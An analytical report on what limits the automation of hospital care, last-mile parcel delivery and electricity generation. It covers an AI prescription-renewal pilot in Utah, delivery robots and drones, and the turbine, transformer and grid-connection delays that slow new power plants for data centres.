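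Doctronic says its AI agreed with doctors 97 per cent of the time and caused no harm. But the early results come from a small sample assessed by the company's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the prescription renewals. In 13 cases flagged for safety concerns, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI.

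Critics argue that renewing a prescription should involve more than signing it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Its chairman, Alan Smith, points out that the list of medicines includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Some of the others require regular blood tests, and researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system has access to the results. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must prove consistently safe in each phase before doctors reduce their oversight.

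Like Utah, Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for medical AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license it. Utah has approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### A hospital ward with free robots

Suppose a patient with a serious infection spends five days, or 120 hours, on a ward. The table uses invented figures to divide up that time. The third column is for a case where robots are free but can't legally make medical decisions, and the last column is for the same case without that restriction.

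| How the patient spends the time | Hours today | With free robots | If robots may also decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and recovery | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Waiting for a licensed person's decision | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Waiting for scans and tests | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting for staff to move, treat or clean | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for help at home or a care-home place | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 85 | 72 |

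With free robots, each bed could serve about 1.4 times as many patients, or 1.7 times as many if the law also let the robots make the decisions. Antibiotics and healing would still take 60 hours of each stay, so no improvement in staffing could more than double the number of patients. More than half of the robots' gain comes from care at home, because patients who are ready to leave often have nobody to look after them there. If those patients would accept only human carers, the ward could treat 1.1 times as many people with robots, or 1.3 times as many with the change in law.

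With the robots, hospitals could also reopen beds closed for lack of staff and run operating theatres through the night. After that, growth would require more buildings and scanners. The quality of care might improve even where hospitals treated no more patients. In a study of 300 hospitals in nine European countries, Linda Aiken and colleagues linked each extra patient per nurse to 7 per cent higher odds of a surgical patient dying within 30 days. This doesn't prove that more nurses would prevent those deaths, but a robot as capable as a nurse at every bedside would probably notice some emergencies sooner.

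### Who signs, who pays and who answers for mistakes

Removing the wait for decisions would require regulators to let machines finish some cases alone, which they have already done once for a narrow task. In 2018, after a trial with 900 patients, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the eye software later used in Bangladesh to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The agency has not authorised any AI chatbot, and it isn't clear whether Doctronic needs its approval. States license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, so a machine that acts like a doctor can end up outside both systems.

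Liability is just as unsettled. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue the doctor, who is insured. With Doctronic, the blame could fall on the developer, a doctor who checked an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms limit damages and deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, though Doctronic does have malpractice insurance. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, says courts haven't settled such questions, mostly because nobody has brought them the cases. Hospitals are likely to keep a doctor in the process until they know who will pay for an error.

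The way clinics are paid can also discourage them from using time-saving AI. A clinic paid per visit loses money when software makes a visit unnecessary, while one paid a fixed sum per patient keeps the saving. The clinic paid per visit has more reason to buy a scribe, but if the scribe brings in $167 a month per clinician, a subscription that costs more than that is worth buying only if it makes staff less exhausted. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has paid for the autonomous eye test since 2021, which gives clinics a reason to use it.

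Some medical visits help patients in ways beyond their stated purpose. A doctor renewing blood-pressure tablets, for example, may notice a suspicious mole. Mello warns in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients who renew online miss a chance for preventive care.

Patients' wishes about AI depend on the task. In a survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 60 per cent would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Yet 65 per cent would want AI used in their skin cancer screening, while 79 per cent would not want a chatbot for mental health support. The survey took place before most people had used chatbots, and someone facing a six-month wait for a therapist might choose differently. Preferences about physical care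 may vary as much. Some people would find it less embarrassing to have a machine wash them, but would still want a person to tell them they have cancer.

Healthcare could become less labour-intensive even if patients strongly prefer to be cared for by people. Suppose a ward provides eight hours of staff time per patient each day, and each patient wants a person for one of those hours. If robots could do the other seven hours of work, the same staff could look after eight times as many patients, provided the hospital had enough beds.

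## Last-mile logistics, from the kerb to the door

Self-driving vans would automate only part of last-mile delivery, because couriers do much of their work outside the van. Delivery looks like the easiest of the five sectors to automate because self-driving cars already carry passengers in several cities. Few people also mind whether a person or a machine brings their parcels, whereas patients may insist on a human nurse.

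The consultancy BCG puts the last mile at 50 to 60 per cent of total delivery costs, based on a 2025 study of parcel carriers and large shippers in Europe and North America. The share varies with the length of the journey, but a high figure is plausible because one lorry driver can move a thousand or more parcels between cities, while a courier delivers perhaps a hundred in a day.

### A day on a parcel round

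In October 2016 researchers accompanied drivers on 25 rounds in central London. The average round took 7.3 hours, according to Allen, Bates and colleagues, in *Surveys of next-day last-mile parcel operations in central London*, and the driver delivered 118 items to 72 customers. A round goes roughly like this:

1. **Loading.** Staff pack the van in reverse order, so that the first parcels out are the last ones in. This happens at the depot, before the 7.3 hours begin.
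2. **Driving.** Within the delivery area, the vans averaged 7 km an hour.
3. **Parking.** The driver stopped 37 times, nearly always on the street, and served about two customers from each stop.
4. **Sorting.** At each stop, the driver finds the right parcels in the back of the van.
5. **Walking.** The driver walked 7.9 km in all, or 105 metres per customer.
6. **Entering.** The entrance may be round the back, at a different address from the one on the parcel. In the City of London, drivers needed lifts or stairs to reach 15 to 20 per cent of customers.
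7. **Handing over.** The driver finds someone to take the parcel and sign for it, or decides what to do if nobody is there.

The van was parked for 62 per cent of the round. Assuming drivers walk at 5 km an hour, the time divides as follows.

| Part of the round | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, including to and from the depot | 166 | 38% |
| Walking | 95 | 22% |
| Sorting, entering buildings and handing over | 177 | 40% |

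The largest part of last-mile delivery work is neither driving nor walking. The work also depends on local knowledge, and *Understanding the Impact of E-commerce on Last-Mile Light Goods Vehicle Activity*, by Allen, Piecyk and colleagues, reports large differences between experienced and novice drivers. Neither carrier surveyed planned its rounds with routing software. Managers explained that such software treats the customer's address as the place to park and ignores the walk.

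Failed deliveries add to the work. By value, only about 8 per cent of what people in the UK bought online in 2016 would fit through a letterbox. An earlier industry estimate was that 13 to 14 per cent of UK online orders arrived late or when the customer was out, which cost retailers and carriers £771 million in 2014. *Final 50 Feet of the Urban Goods Delivery System*, a Seattle study, reports carriers' estimates that 8 to 10 per cent of first delivery attempts in US cities fail.

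### What a self-driving van could save

If the courier's other work takes 62 per cent of the round, the 1/*h* bound is about 1.6. Even if driving took no time, a courier could deliver at most 190 parcels in a 7.3-hour round instead of 118. The parked share ranged from 33 to 77 per cent across the 25 rounds, so the bound ranges from 3 down to 1.3. Suburban couriers probably have more to gain than those in central London, because they drive further between customers and rarely need a lift.

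The actual saving would be smaller, because a courier riding in a self-driving van still has to sit through the journey. The van saves time only if the courier can sort parcels on the way, or if the van drives ahead and waits at the end of the street. If the courier could use half the driving time for other work, the round would be about 1.2 times as fast.

To get closer to 1.6, couriers would have to stay on foot while vans bring them parcels. UPS tried this in London with electric trolleys, which a van restocked twice a day. According to Transport for London's *London light freight walking trial*, drivers found the work less stressful and delivered 12,000 parcels in ten months. That is fewer than 60 per working day, about half the average van round, though this may be because the trial had few parcels to deliver.

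Driverless vans are most common in China, where the manufacturer Neolix said in 2025 that it had deployed more than 10,000. They typically carry parcels from a depot to a neighbourhood station, and a courier or the customer carries them the rest of the way. In Phoenix, the delivery company DoorDash began sending some orders in Waymo's self-driving cars in 2025. Customers have to walk out to the car and open the boot.

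### Robots, drones and lockers

Each alternative to the courier removes a different part of the round.

| Method | Work it removes | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving van | Driving and parking | Sorting, walking, entering, handing over |
| Pavement robot | A courier's short trip from a shop or restaurant | Loading the robot, coming outside to meet it |
| Drone | The whole road journey | Loading, collecting the parcel from the garden |
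| Parcel locker | Walking to each door, waiting for customers | Driving, filling the locker, fetching the parcel |
| Van-to-door robot | Walking and carrying | Locked doors, lifts, absent customers |

Pavement robots mostly deliver meals. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 robots in the US by August 2026 and served over 4,000 restaurants, according to DoNews' *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026). In the UK, Deliveroo planned to introduce robots from the Californian company Coco in London's Canary Wharf in October, then in five other places. They will take short, low-margin trips, and riders will take the longer ones (Browning, 2026, *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*). Coco's robots in Washington also take orders that drivers don't want, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). So for now, these robots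 may add deliveries more than they replace couriers.

DoorDash's own robot, Dot, can carry about 14 kg and also uses roads and cycle lanes, at up to 32 km an hour. But McClure (2026) writes in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that delivery robots too often fail to follow the rules of the road or pavement.

Drones avoid traffic but carry little. The standard aircraft of Wing, Google's sister company, can carry about 1 kg up to 10 km, and Zipline's newer model can carry 3.6 kg up to 16 km. Zipline said in January 2026 that it had made over two million deliveries since it started in 2016. According to the mailing company Pitney Bowes, Americans received 22.4 billion parcels in 2024, which is more than two million an hour.

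Drone delivery costs are mostly secret, but in 2022 Insider reported that Amazon had internally forecast a cost of $63 per delivery in 2025. There have also been accidents, including one in October 2025 when two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona within minutes of each other.

Lockers can shorten deliveries without robotics. In a 62-storey Seattle office tower, drivers spent 12.2 minutes of an average 20-minute visit riding lifts and going from door to door, according to Urban Freight Lab's *The Final 50 Feet Urban Goods Delivery System* (2018). The researchers then put a locker near the entrance. A trip to the locker took 5.6 minutes, compared with an average of 27 minutes for door-to-door trips.

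The 78 per cent saving comes from a single locker trip with one parcel, so it is a best case. Putting that parcel in the locker took 0.6 minutes. At the same rate, a trip with ten parcels would take 11 minutes, which is still about 60 per cent less than 27 minutes.

The locker also moves work to customers. If ten people each take three minutes to fetch a parcel, they spend 30 minutes in total to save the driver 16. They may still prefer the locker if it saves them waiting at home. In the UK, collection points and lockers handled only 1 per cent of online sales by value in 2016, partly because customers had to pay for them. Networks have grown since, but many items are still too big for a locker.

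Robots that carry parcels from the van to the door are still at the trial stage. In 2025 the Swiss company RIVR began testing one in Austin, Texas. It has wheels on the ends of its four legs so that it can climb front steps. A robot that did only the walking would save at most 22 per cent of the courier's time on the London rounds.

### How many vehicles one person can help

Driverless vehicles still need people. When a Waymo car can't interpret something, such as an unclear lane closure, it can ask a remote assistant, who advises but doesn't steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provided 400,000 rides a week, so each ride needed at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. This figure excludes the time of mechanics and of the depot workers who clean the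 cars, one of whom describes the job in Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026).

Seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, refused to tell the US Senate how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The example below uses invented figures to show how much that frequency matters.

Suppose a courier costs $30 an hour and delivers three meals in that time, so each delivery costs $10 in labour. A robot delivers two meals an hour while it is moving. About once an hour it gets stuck and needs a remote helper, also paid $30 an hour, for two minutes on average. If several robots get stuck at once, they queue for help. The table uses a standard queueing formula for one helper and robots that get stuck at random.

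| Robots per helper | Average wait for help | Robots moving at any time | Labour cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.97 | $15.50 |
| 5 | 17 seconds | 4.8 | $3.11 |
| 10 | 46 seconds | 9.6 | $1.57 |
| 20 | 2.5 minutes | 18.6 | $0.81 |
| 40 | 19 minutes | 29.6 | $0.51 |

With one helper per robot, labour costs more than it does with couriers. Increasing the number of robots per helper from one to ten saves nearly $14 an order, but going from ten to 40 saves only about $1 more and would leave a quarter of the robots standing still. If each robot needed help only once every three hours, one person could look after 40 with an average wait of about a minute and a half. Reducing how often robots need help therefore matters more than giving each helper more robots. Beyond about ten robots per helper, most of the remaining cost is in the machines, their repairs and the people who load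 them.

Remote help can also introduce errors. US crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Overall, however, Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers. That result is for passenger cars and may not apply to delivery vans, which stop far more often.

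### Rules for drones, vans and pavements

US drone operators generally have to keep their aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. Delivery companies already fly under such exceptions, which the FAA approves case by case. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule (Part 108) that would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. The rule had gone to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there the day after the deadline, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

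The main dispute is over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants delivery drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. That would probably make drones heavier or more expensive, but a pilot without a transmitter can't easily see a small drone in time to avoid it.

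US rules for driverless road vehicles differ by state and city. Texas now requires driverless fleets to have a licence and an emergency plan, after robotaxis got in the way of ambulances and other emergency services, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Minneapolis has considered requiring a paid human monitor in every self-driving car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). If a city applied that rule to delivery vans, automation would save no labour, because each van would still need a person on board however good the software became.

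### A suburb and a block of flats with free robots

In a suburb, free robots as capable as people would remove most of the cost of delivery. Suppose a van takes eight hours to visit 120 houses, five of them driving and three at the doors. If four robots ride along and serve neighbouring houses at the same time, the three hours shrink to 45 minutes and the round takes five and three-quarter hours. If the van also ran for 16 hours a day instead of eight, it could deliver 2.8 times as many parcels. To deliver more, the carrier would need more vans, which would eventually fill the roads.

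Blocks of flats have a different limit, the lift. In the Seattle tower, the driver visited an average of seven floors in 27 minutes. If seven robots went up together, one for each floor, and the lift took five minutes to drop them off and five to collect them, with each robot spending three minutes on its floor, the trip would take 13 minutes. Sending 20 robots wouldn't shorten the ten minutes of lift time, and residents need the lift too.

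A free robot would be more useful if it stayed in the building. It could accept every parcel in the lobby and take each one upstairs when the resident came home. The van could leave within minutes, and few deliveries would fail. But the building's owner would have to agree, and getting permission can take a long time even for simple equipment. The researchers in Seattle needed nearly a year to get approval for a locker that stood in the tower for a few weeks.

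### Convenience or output

Slow delivery is unlikely to hold back total output by much. Parcel delivery worldwide, not counting pickup, sorting and transport between cities, cost about €70 billion a year in the mid-2010s, according to the consultancy McKinsey. That was roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. Even if delivery made up 1 per cent of the economy, never improved and had an elasticity of substitution of only 0.3 with everything else, total output could still grow about sevenfold under the static formula.

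Delivery also has a substitute. *Bricks or Clicks?*, a study of retail costs, notes that the last mile can be either a delivery by truck or the shopper's own trip to the store. If couriers become scarce and expensive, people can collect more of their shopping themselves. They lose time and convenience, but GDP hardly reflects this loss because it doesn't count the hours they spend driving to the shops. Collection works less well for people who can't easily leave home, and for a workshop that has stopped because it needs a spare part today.

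Delivery could matter more if AI and robots made goods much cheaper. If Americans ordered five times as many parcels and couriers worked as they do now, the country would need about 8.5 million couriers and postal workers, as many people as construction firms now employ. But a new courier can start work far sooner than a new electrician, and carriers could save labour by sending more parcels to lockers.

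### What buildings and customers would have to change

Machines would need a way into buildings to replace couriers completely in the last mile. Doors and lifts would have to respond to secure digital requests, and maps would have to show which entrance deliveries actually use. A courier can press every buzzer until someone answers, but residents might not want a robot to do the same. Developers could build parcel hatches into new blocks, but most people will live in existing buildings for decades.

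Customers would also have to accept deliveries to a locked box or shared lobby while they are out, and give up signing for most of them. Returns need a solution too, since British shoppers send back 20 to 30 per cent by value of the clothes and shoes they buy online, and drones that drop parcels can't easily pick them up.

Cheaper delivery may persuade people to make these changes. In a UK survey that Allen and colleagues cite, 83 per cent of shoppers routinely chose the cheapest delivery option. If a parcel box at the gate saved a few pounds on every order, many households would probably install one. Robots could then deliver to the gate without having to open the front door.

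## Energy generation, where equipment and permits take longer than labour

Unlike last-mile delivery, electricity generation needs few workers to serve many customers. One gigawatt (GW) is enough for about 750,000 US homes, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A gas plant of that size needs only a few dozen people to run it, and output per job in US utilities is about four times the national average. Hiring more operators would add little electricity, since the slow part is building new plants and connecting them to the grid.

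### Power, energy and delivery

Power is the rate at which a plant supplies electricity, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. A one-gigawatt plant running at full output all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. A solar farm with the same capacity, meaning the same maximum power, produces roughly a quarter of that in a sunny part of the US, and nothing after dark. A grid can therefore have plenty of energy over the year and still run short of power on a hot evening.

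Grid planners count only the capacity they can rely on when supply is tightest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, expects the US to gain barely 15 GW of this dependable capacity a year. Developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Most of that is solar farms and batteries, which planners count at less than their full capacity, and the 15 GW is also net of plant closures.

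Electricity then has to reach customers through transmission lines, which carry it between regions, and connections, which join plants and large customers to those lines. Either can run short of capacity even when power stations are idle. OpenAI's data centre site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but when The Information reported on it, the grid could supply only eight.

### How much electricity data centres will use

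US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, base their forecast on expected chip shipments and the estimated power draw of each chip. EPRI, an electricity research institute, counts data centre projects instead and gets a similar range of 9 to 17 per cent.

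The central forecast implies an increase of 457 TWh in six years, equivalent to 52 GW running constantly. This would be a third of all growth in US electricity use. Most of the rest would come from electric cars, heating and factories.

Together, these forecasts imply that US electricity use will grow by about 5 per cent a year between 2024 and 2030. In the first half of 2026 it grew only about 1 per cent, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The forecasts may be too high, but some customers are also still waiting for a connection. In Texas, large customers have asked to connect about 226 GW, 77 per cent of it for data centres, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. The most the Texas grid had ever supplied at once was 85.9 GW (Gillett, 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). Nobody expects all of those projects to open, and some developers apply in several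 places for the same one.

### A gas plant, a solar farm and a reactor

A large gas plant needs a site near a pipeline and a transmission line, an air permit, a grid connection and a turbine. US law gives regulators a year to decide on a complete application for a major air permit, and building usually takes two to three years. Getting a turbine now takes longer than either step. GE Vernova is accepting reservations for delivery in 2031, and its main competitors, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, are also booking four to five years ahead, according to Utility Dive. A GE Vernova turbine ordered in April 2025 was due in 2028, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers*, so the wait grew from about three years to about five in 15 months.

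In July 2026 GE Vernova had 53 GW of firm turbine orders and another 63 GW of reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Together these equal nearly six years of production at the 20 GW a year it expected to reach that summer. The company plans to reach 30 GW a year by 2030. Manufacturers have reason to expand cautiously, because the last boom ended in overcapacity, and GE and Siemens each cut thousands of jobs in 2017. The shortage is therefore partly a result of manufacturers' decisions about how much to expand when they don't know how long the current boom will last.

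A solar farm with batteries needs no turbine, and its panels and batteries are fairly easy to buy. Crews can build a large one in 12 to 18 months, but the developer first has to lease land, get local permission and wait for a grid connection. Even so, solar farms and batteries are opening much faster than gas plants. US developers opened 368 power plants in the first half of 2026, according to Climate Solutions News (2026). TMIA's *So much solar* (2026) reports that 207 of these were solar farms, 95 were batteries and only three were combined-cycle plants, which are large, efficient gas plants. The two biggest new plants were wind farms that took most of a decade.

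Solar farms and gas plants both need transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that links a power station to the grid. GE Vernova has since spent $5.3 billion to take full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE, a business that Knowledge at Wharton calls a chokepoint.

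Nuclear plants take longest. The developers of Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Crews poured its first concrete in March 2013, and the reactor first supplied the grid in April 2023, 15 years after the application. Labour mattered far more at Vogtle than at a solar farm. The site employed up to about 9,000 people, and crews had to redo work because designs were incomplete and parts were badly made.

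### The queue for a connection

Before a new plant can connect, the grid operator has to check that it won't overload lines elsewhere. Gillett describes the usual steps:

1. The developer submits a request and joins the queue.
2. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant added, finds the equipment that would overload and estimates the cost of upgrading it.
3. The developer decides whether to continue at that price.
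4. The operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives a second estimate.
5. Both sides sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.

According to *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025), this process dates from 2003, when the grid had fewer and larger plants. It works badly with thousands of applicants because each study assumes that earlier projects will pay for their upgrades. If one of them withdraws, the operator may have to repeat its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. In an extreme case that Gillett cites, a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened. Unpredictable costs encourage developers to submit several requests to see which is cheapest, and the extra requests lengthen the queue.

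The US interconnection queue has been shrinking since late 2023, when it held nearly 2,600 GW. Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. For June 2026, Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 1,919 GW, while S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) gives 1,740 GW from its own tracking.

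Each of these totals exceeds the combined capacity of all US power plants, but they are a poor guide to future supply. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, only 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 per cent had been withdrawn. Rule changes can also alter the total quickly. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, cut its queue from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), partly by closing it to new requests and making old applicants reapply. Projects totalling more than 200 GW then qualified for the first round of studies under its new process.

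The median wait between a plant's request and its opening rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 5.5 years in 2025. It then fell to 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026. That fall is encouraging, but it covers only six months, and most of these plants applied before the main federal reforms took effect in 2024.

### The critical path

Some of these waits overlap. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finish date, so shortening any other step doesn't make the project finish sooner. The following example uses invented times for a large gas plant, but the turbine wait and the 58 months from connection request to operation match recent US figures.

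| Step | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and contracts | The decision to build | 6 |
| Permits | Site and design | 18 |
| Turbine delivery | Contracts | 60 |
| Transformer delivery | Contracts | 33 |
| Connection study and agreement | Site and design | 38 |
| Grid upgrades | Connection agreement | 16 |
| Foundations and buildings | Permits | 12 |
| Installing the turbine | Turbine delivery, foundations | 12 |
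| Testing | Installation, transformer, grid upgrades | 4 |

The longest chain of steps runs through the turbine and takes 6 + 60 + 12 + 4 = 82 months. The chain through the grid connection takes 64 months, so it has 18 months to spare. The next table shows what happens when some steps take half as long.

| What takes half as long | Months to full operation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 |
| All building work, including grid upgrades | 76 |
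| Turbine delivery | 64 |
| Turbine delivery and the connection study | 52 |
| All of these | 46 |

Doubling the speed of every crew saves 20 months of work but brings the opening forward by only six months, or 7 per cent, because the finished foundations would sit unused for longer until the turbine arrived. Halving the wait for the turbine saves 18 months, after which the grid connection determines the opening date.

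A solar farm with the same connection timetable would open after 64 months. If its crews need 12 months and work while the utility upgrades the grid, halving the construction time doesn't change the opening date.

Developers can finish projects sooner by starting some steps early. A company that reserves a turbine two years before it chooses a site takes most of that time off the critical path, but it risks losing its deposit if the project fails. This helps explain why reservations make up more than half of GE Vernova's backlog.

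### The United States and China

China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, while the US added 53 GW. The two figures differ in scope, since China's includes rooftop solar and the US figure includes batteries. China also uses more than twice as much electricity as the US, but even relative to consumption it added about four times as much capacity.

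Cheap solar panels are only part of the reason. In the first ten months of 2025, China added 65 GW of thermal plants, mostly coal, according to CEEP-BIT, an energy research centre in Beijing. US developers planned only 6.3 GW of new gas plants for all of 2026.

China has added generating capacity more slowly in 2026. Its total capacity was 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), and 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That is a net gain of about 270 GW in ten months, compared with 398 GW of new plants in the same months of 2025. Much of the drop occurred because developers had rushed to finish solar farms before less generous pricing rules began in June 2025.

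Demand has also grown more slowly than capacity. Chinese plants averaged the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output between January and October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, as 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports. That is a third of the hours in the period. According to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?*, the government's plan for 2030 requires about 160 GW of new wind and solar a year, well below the recent pace.

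The comparison shows that a large country can build power plants far faster than the US does, so the American pace isn't a physical limit. But the US couldn't match China simply by changing its rules. China's factories, suppliers and crews have grown through decades of rising demand. US utilities had 25 years of little growth, and the consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov that they "got out of practice". Even in China, the first reactor of the same design as Vogtle 3 took nine years from the start of construction to first power, although Chinese builders now usually finish a reactor in five to seven years.

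Texas is a better test of how much the rules matter, because its developers buy the same equipment as those in other states. Its grid operator lets a new plant connect before the utility has finished all the upgrades, provided the plant cuts its output when lines are full. Gillett says this is a large part of why projects get through the queue faster in Texas than on any other US grid. The limit on connections is therefore largely institutional, but the limit on turbines is physical for the next few years, because legal changes can't supply turbines that haven't been built.

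### Whether power will always limit AI

*The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs report in which Jason Tofsky, a banker at the firm, wrote that "power is probably the forever bottleneck." The bank expects data centres worldwide to need 170 per cent more power in 2030 than in 2025. If demand for AI keeps growing faster than anyone can build power plants, each new plant will be too small to meet it by the time it opens. The article supports this with a US grid connection queue of 2,600 GW, but that figure is from the end of 2023, and the queue has since shrunk by about a quarter.

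Gillett argues that the US already has enough electricity but struggles to get it to the right places. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of peak demand a year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Gillett cites a study that found the grid across most of the US could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers disconnected for 22 hours a year.

That is more than the 52 GW of growth in data centre demand that Smith and colleagues expect by 2030. Data centres growing at that pace would use it up in nearly nine years, but all forecast growth in US demand would use it up in about three. The estimate also leaves out transmission bottlenecks, so some of the spare power may be far from any suitable site. Spare capacity could therefore meet the growth in AI's power demand for the next few years, but it can't disprove a "forever" bottleneck, because it is fixed and demand keeps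 growing.

Prices in PJM's area suggest that slow connections have already made power scarcer. Electricity suppliers there paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Gillett reports that the bill would have been 63 per cent lower if 30 per cent of the renewable projects stuck in the queue had been running.

More power wouldn't help every data centre. Goldman directly links local opposition to 76 of the 86 projects it counts as cancelled or significantly delayed since January 2026.

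### Ways round the grid

Data centres can avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts (MW), so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. About a third of planned US data centres are now intended to have their own supply, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

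Generating power from gas on site avoids the connection queue but adds to the demand for turbines. Smaller turbines based on jet engines cost about $1,800 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of large ones, according to an analyst quoted in Utility Dive. On-site generation also needs a gas supply. Oracle warned that it might have to delay or cancel a New Mexico data centre after state regulators blocked the pipeline meant to supply it, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026).

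The other way is to draw less power from the grid when it is under strain. A data centre could connect early if it agreed to switch to batteries or its own generators during peaks. Since each interruption would last a few hours at most, four-hour batteries might be enough. They cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, compared with $2,500 for a combined-cycle gas plant. The grid still has to charge them, but can do so at night.

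Power plants have been slower to adopt flexible grid connections. Outside Texas, most grids pay plants for being available at peak times, and a plant that accepts interruptions loses those payments. Across the organised US grids, 87 per cent of the capacity in connection requests is for guaranteed service, which takes longer to get.

### Robots on solar farms and software in the queue

Solar farms suit robots better than most building sites because the same few movements repeat across open ground. Built Robotics says that two people using its machine can drive up to 300 steel piles a day to support the panels. The Chinese company Leapting reported in 2025 that its robot had mounted almost 10,000 panels at a solar farm in Australia, at about 60 an hour. Both companies are describing their own machines. People still have to bring the panels, check the fixings and do the wiring.

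A large solar farm might have 600,000 panels. At 60 an hour, one robot would need 10,000 hours to install them, and ten robots working 50 hours a week would finish in 20 weeks. Using robots would lower labour costs and free some workers for other sites, though probably few electricians, the trade in shortest supply. As the critical path example shows, the farm might not open any earlier.

Software that speeds up connection studies could save solar farms more time. Many grid operators are adopting automation and AI for these studies, according to the American Public Power Association. The software company Pearl Street Technologies reported that its program took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, nearly two years. The program automates engineering simulations and does not work like a chatbot.

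Few projects will save close to two years from this. Much of the original time went on collecting data, negotiating and waiting for earlier projects to decide, whereas the program started with finished data. Faster studies would still help when a developer withdraws, because the operator could update the other developers' costs within days. But even an instant study wouldn't change the opening date of the gas plant in the example, because the plant would still have to wait for its turbine.

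### Power plants with free robots

Suppose that free robots as capable as people did all the building work in a quarter of the time, and that AI cut the initial design and contracts from six months to one. The table applies these assumptions to the gas plant and solar farm from the example, and to the timetable of the Vogtle 3 reactor. The assumed cut in the reactor's construction time is smaller, from ten years to four, because concrete would still have to set and inspectors would still have to check the welds.

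| Plant | Years today | Years with free robots | Longest remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 6.8 | 5.7 | Turbine, 5 years |
| Solar with batteries | 5.3 | 3.9 | Connection study and agreement, 3.2 years |
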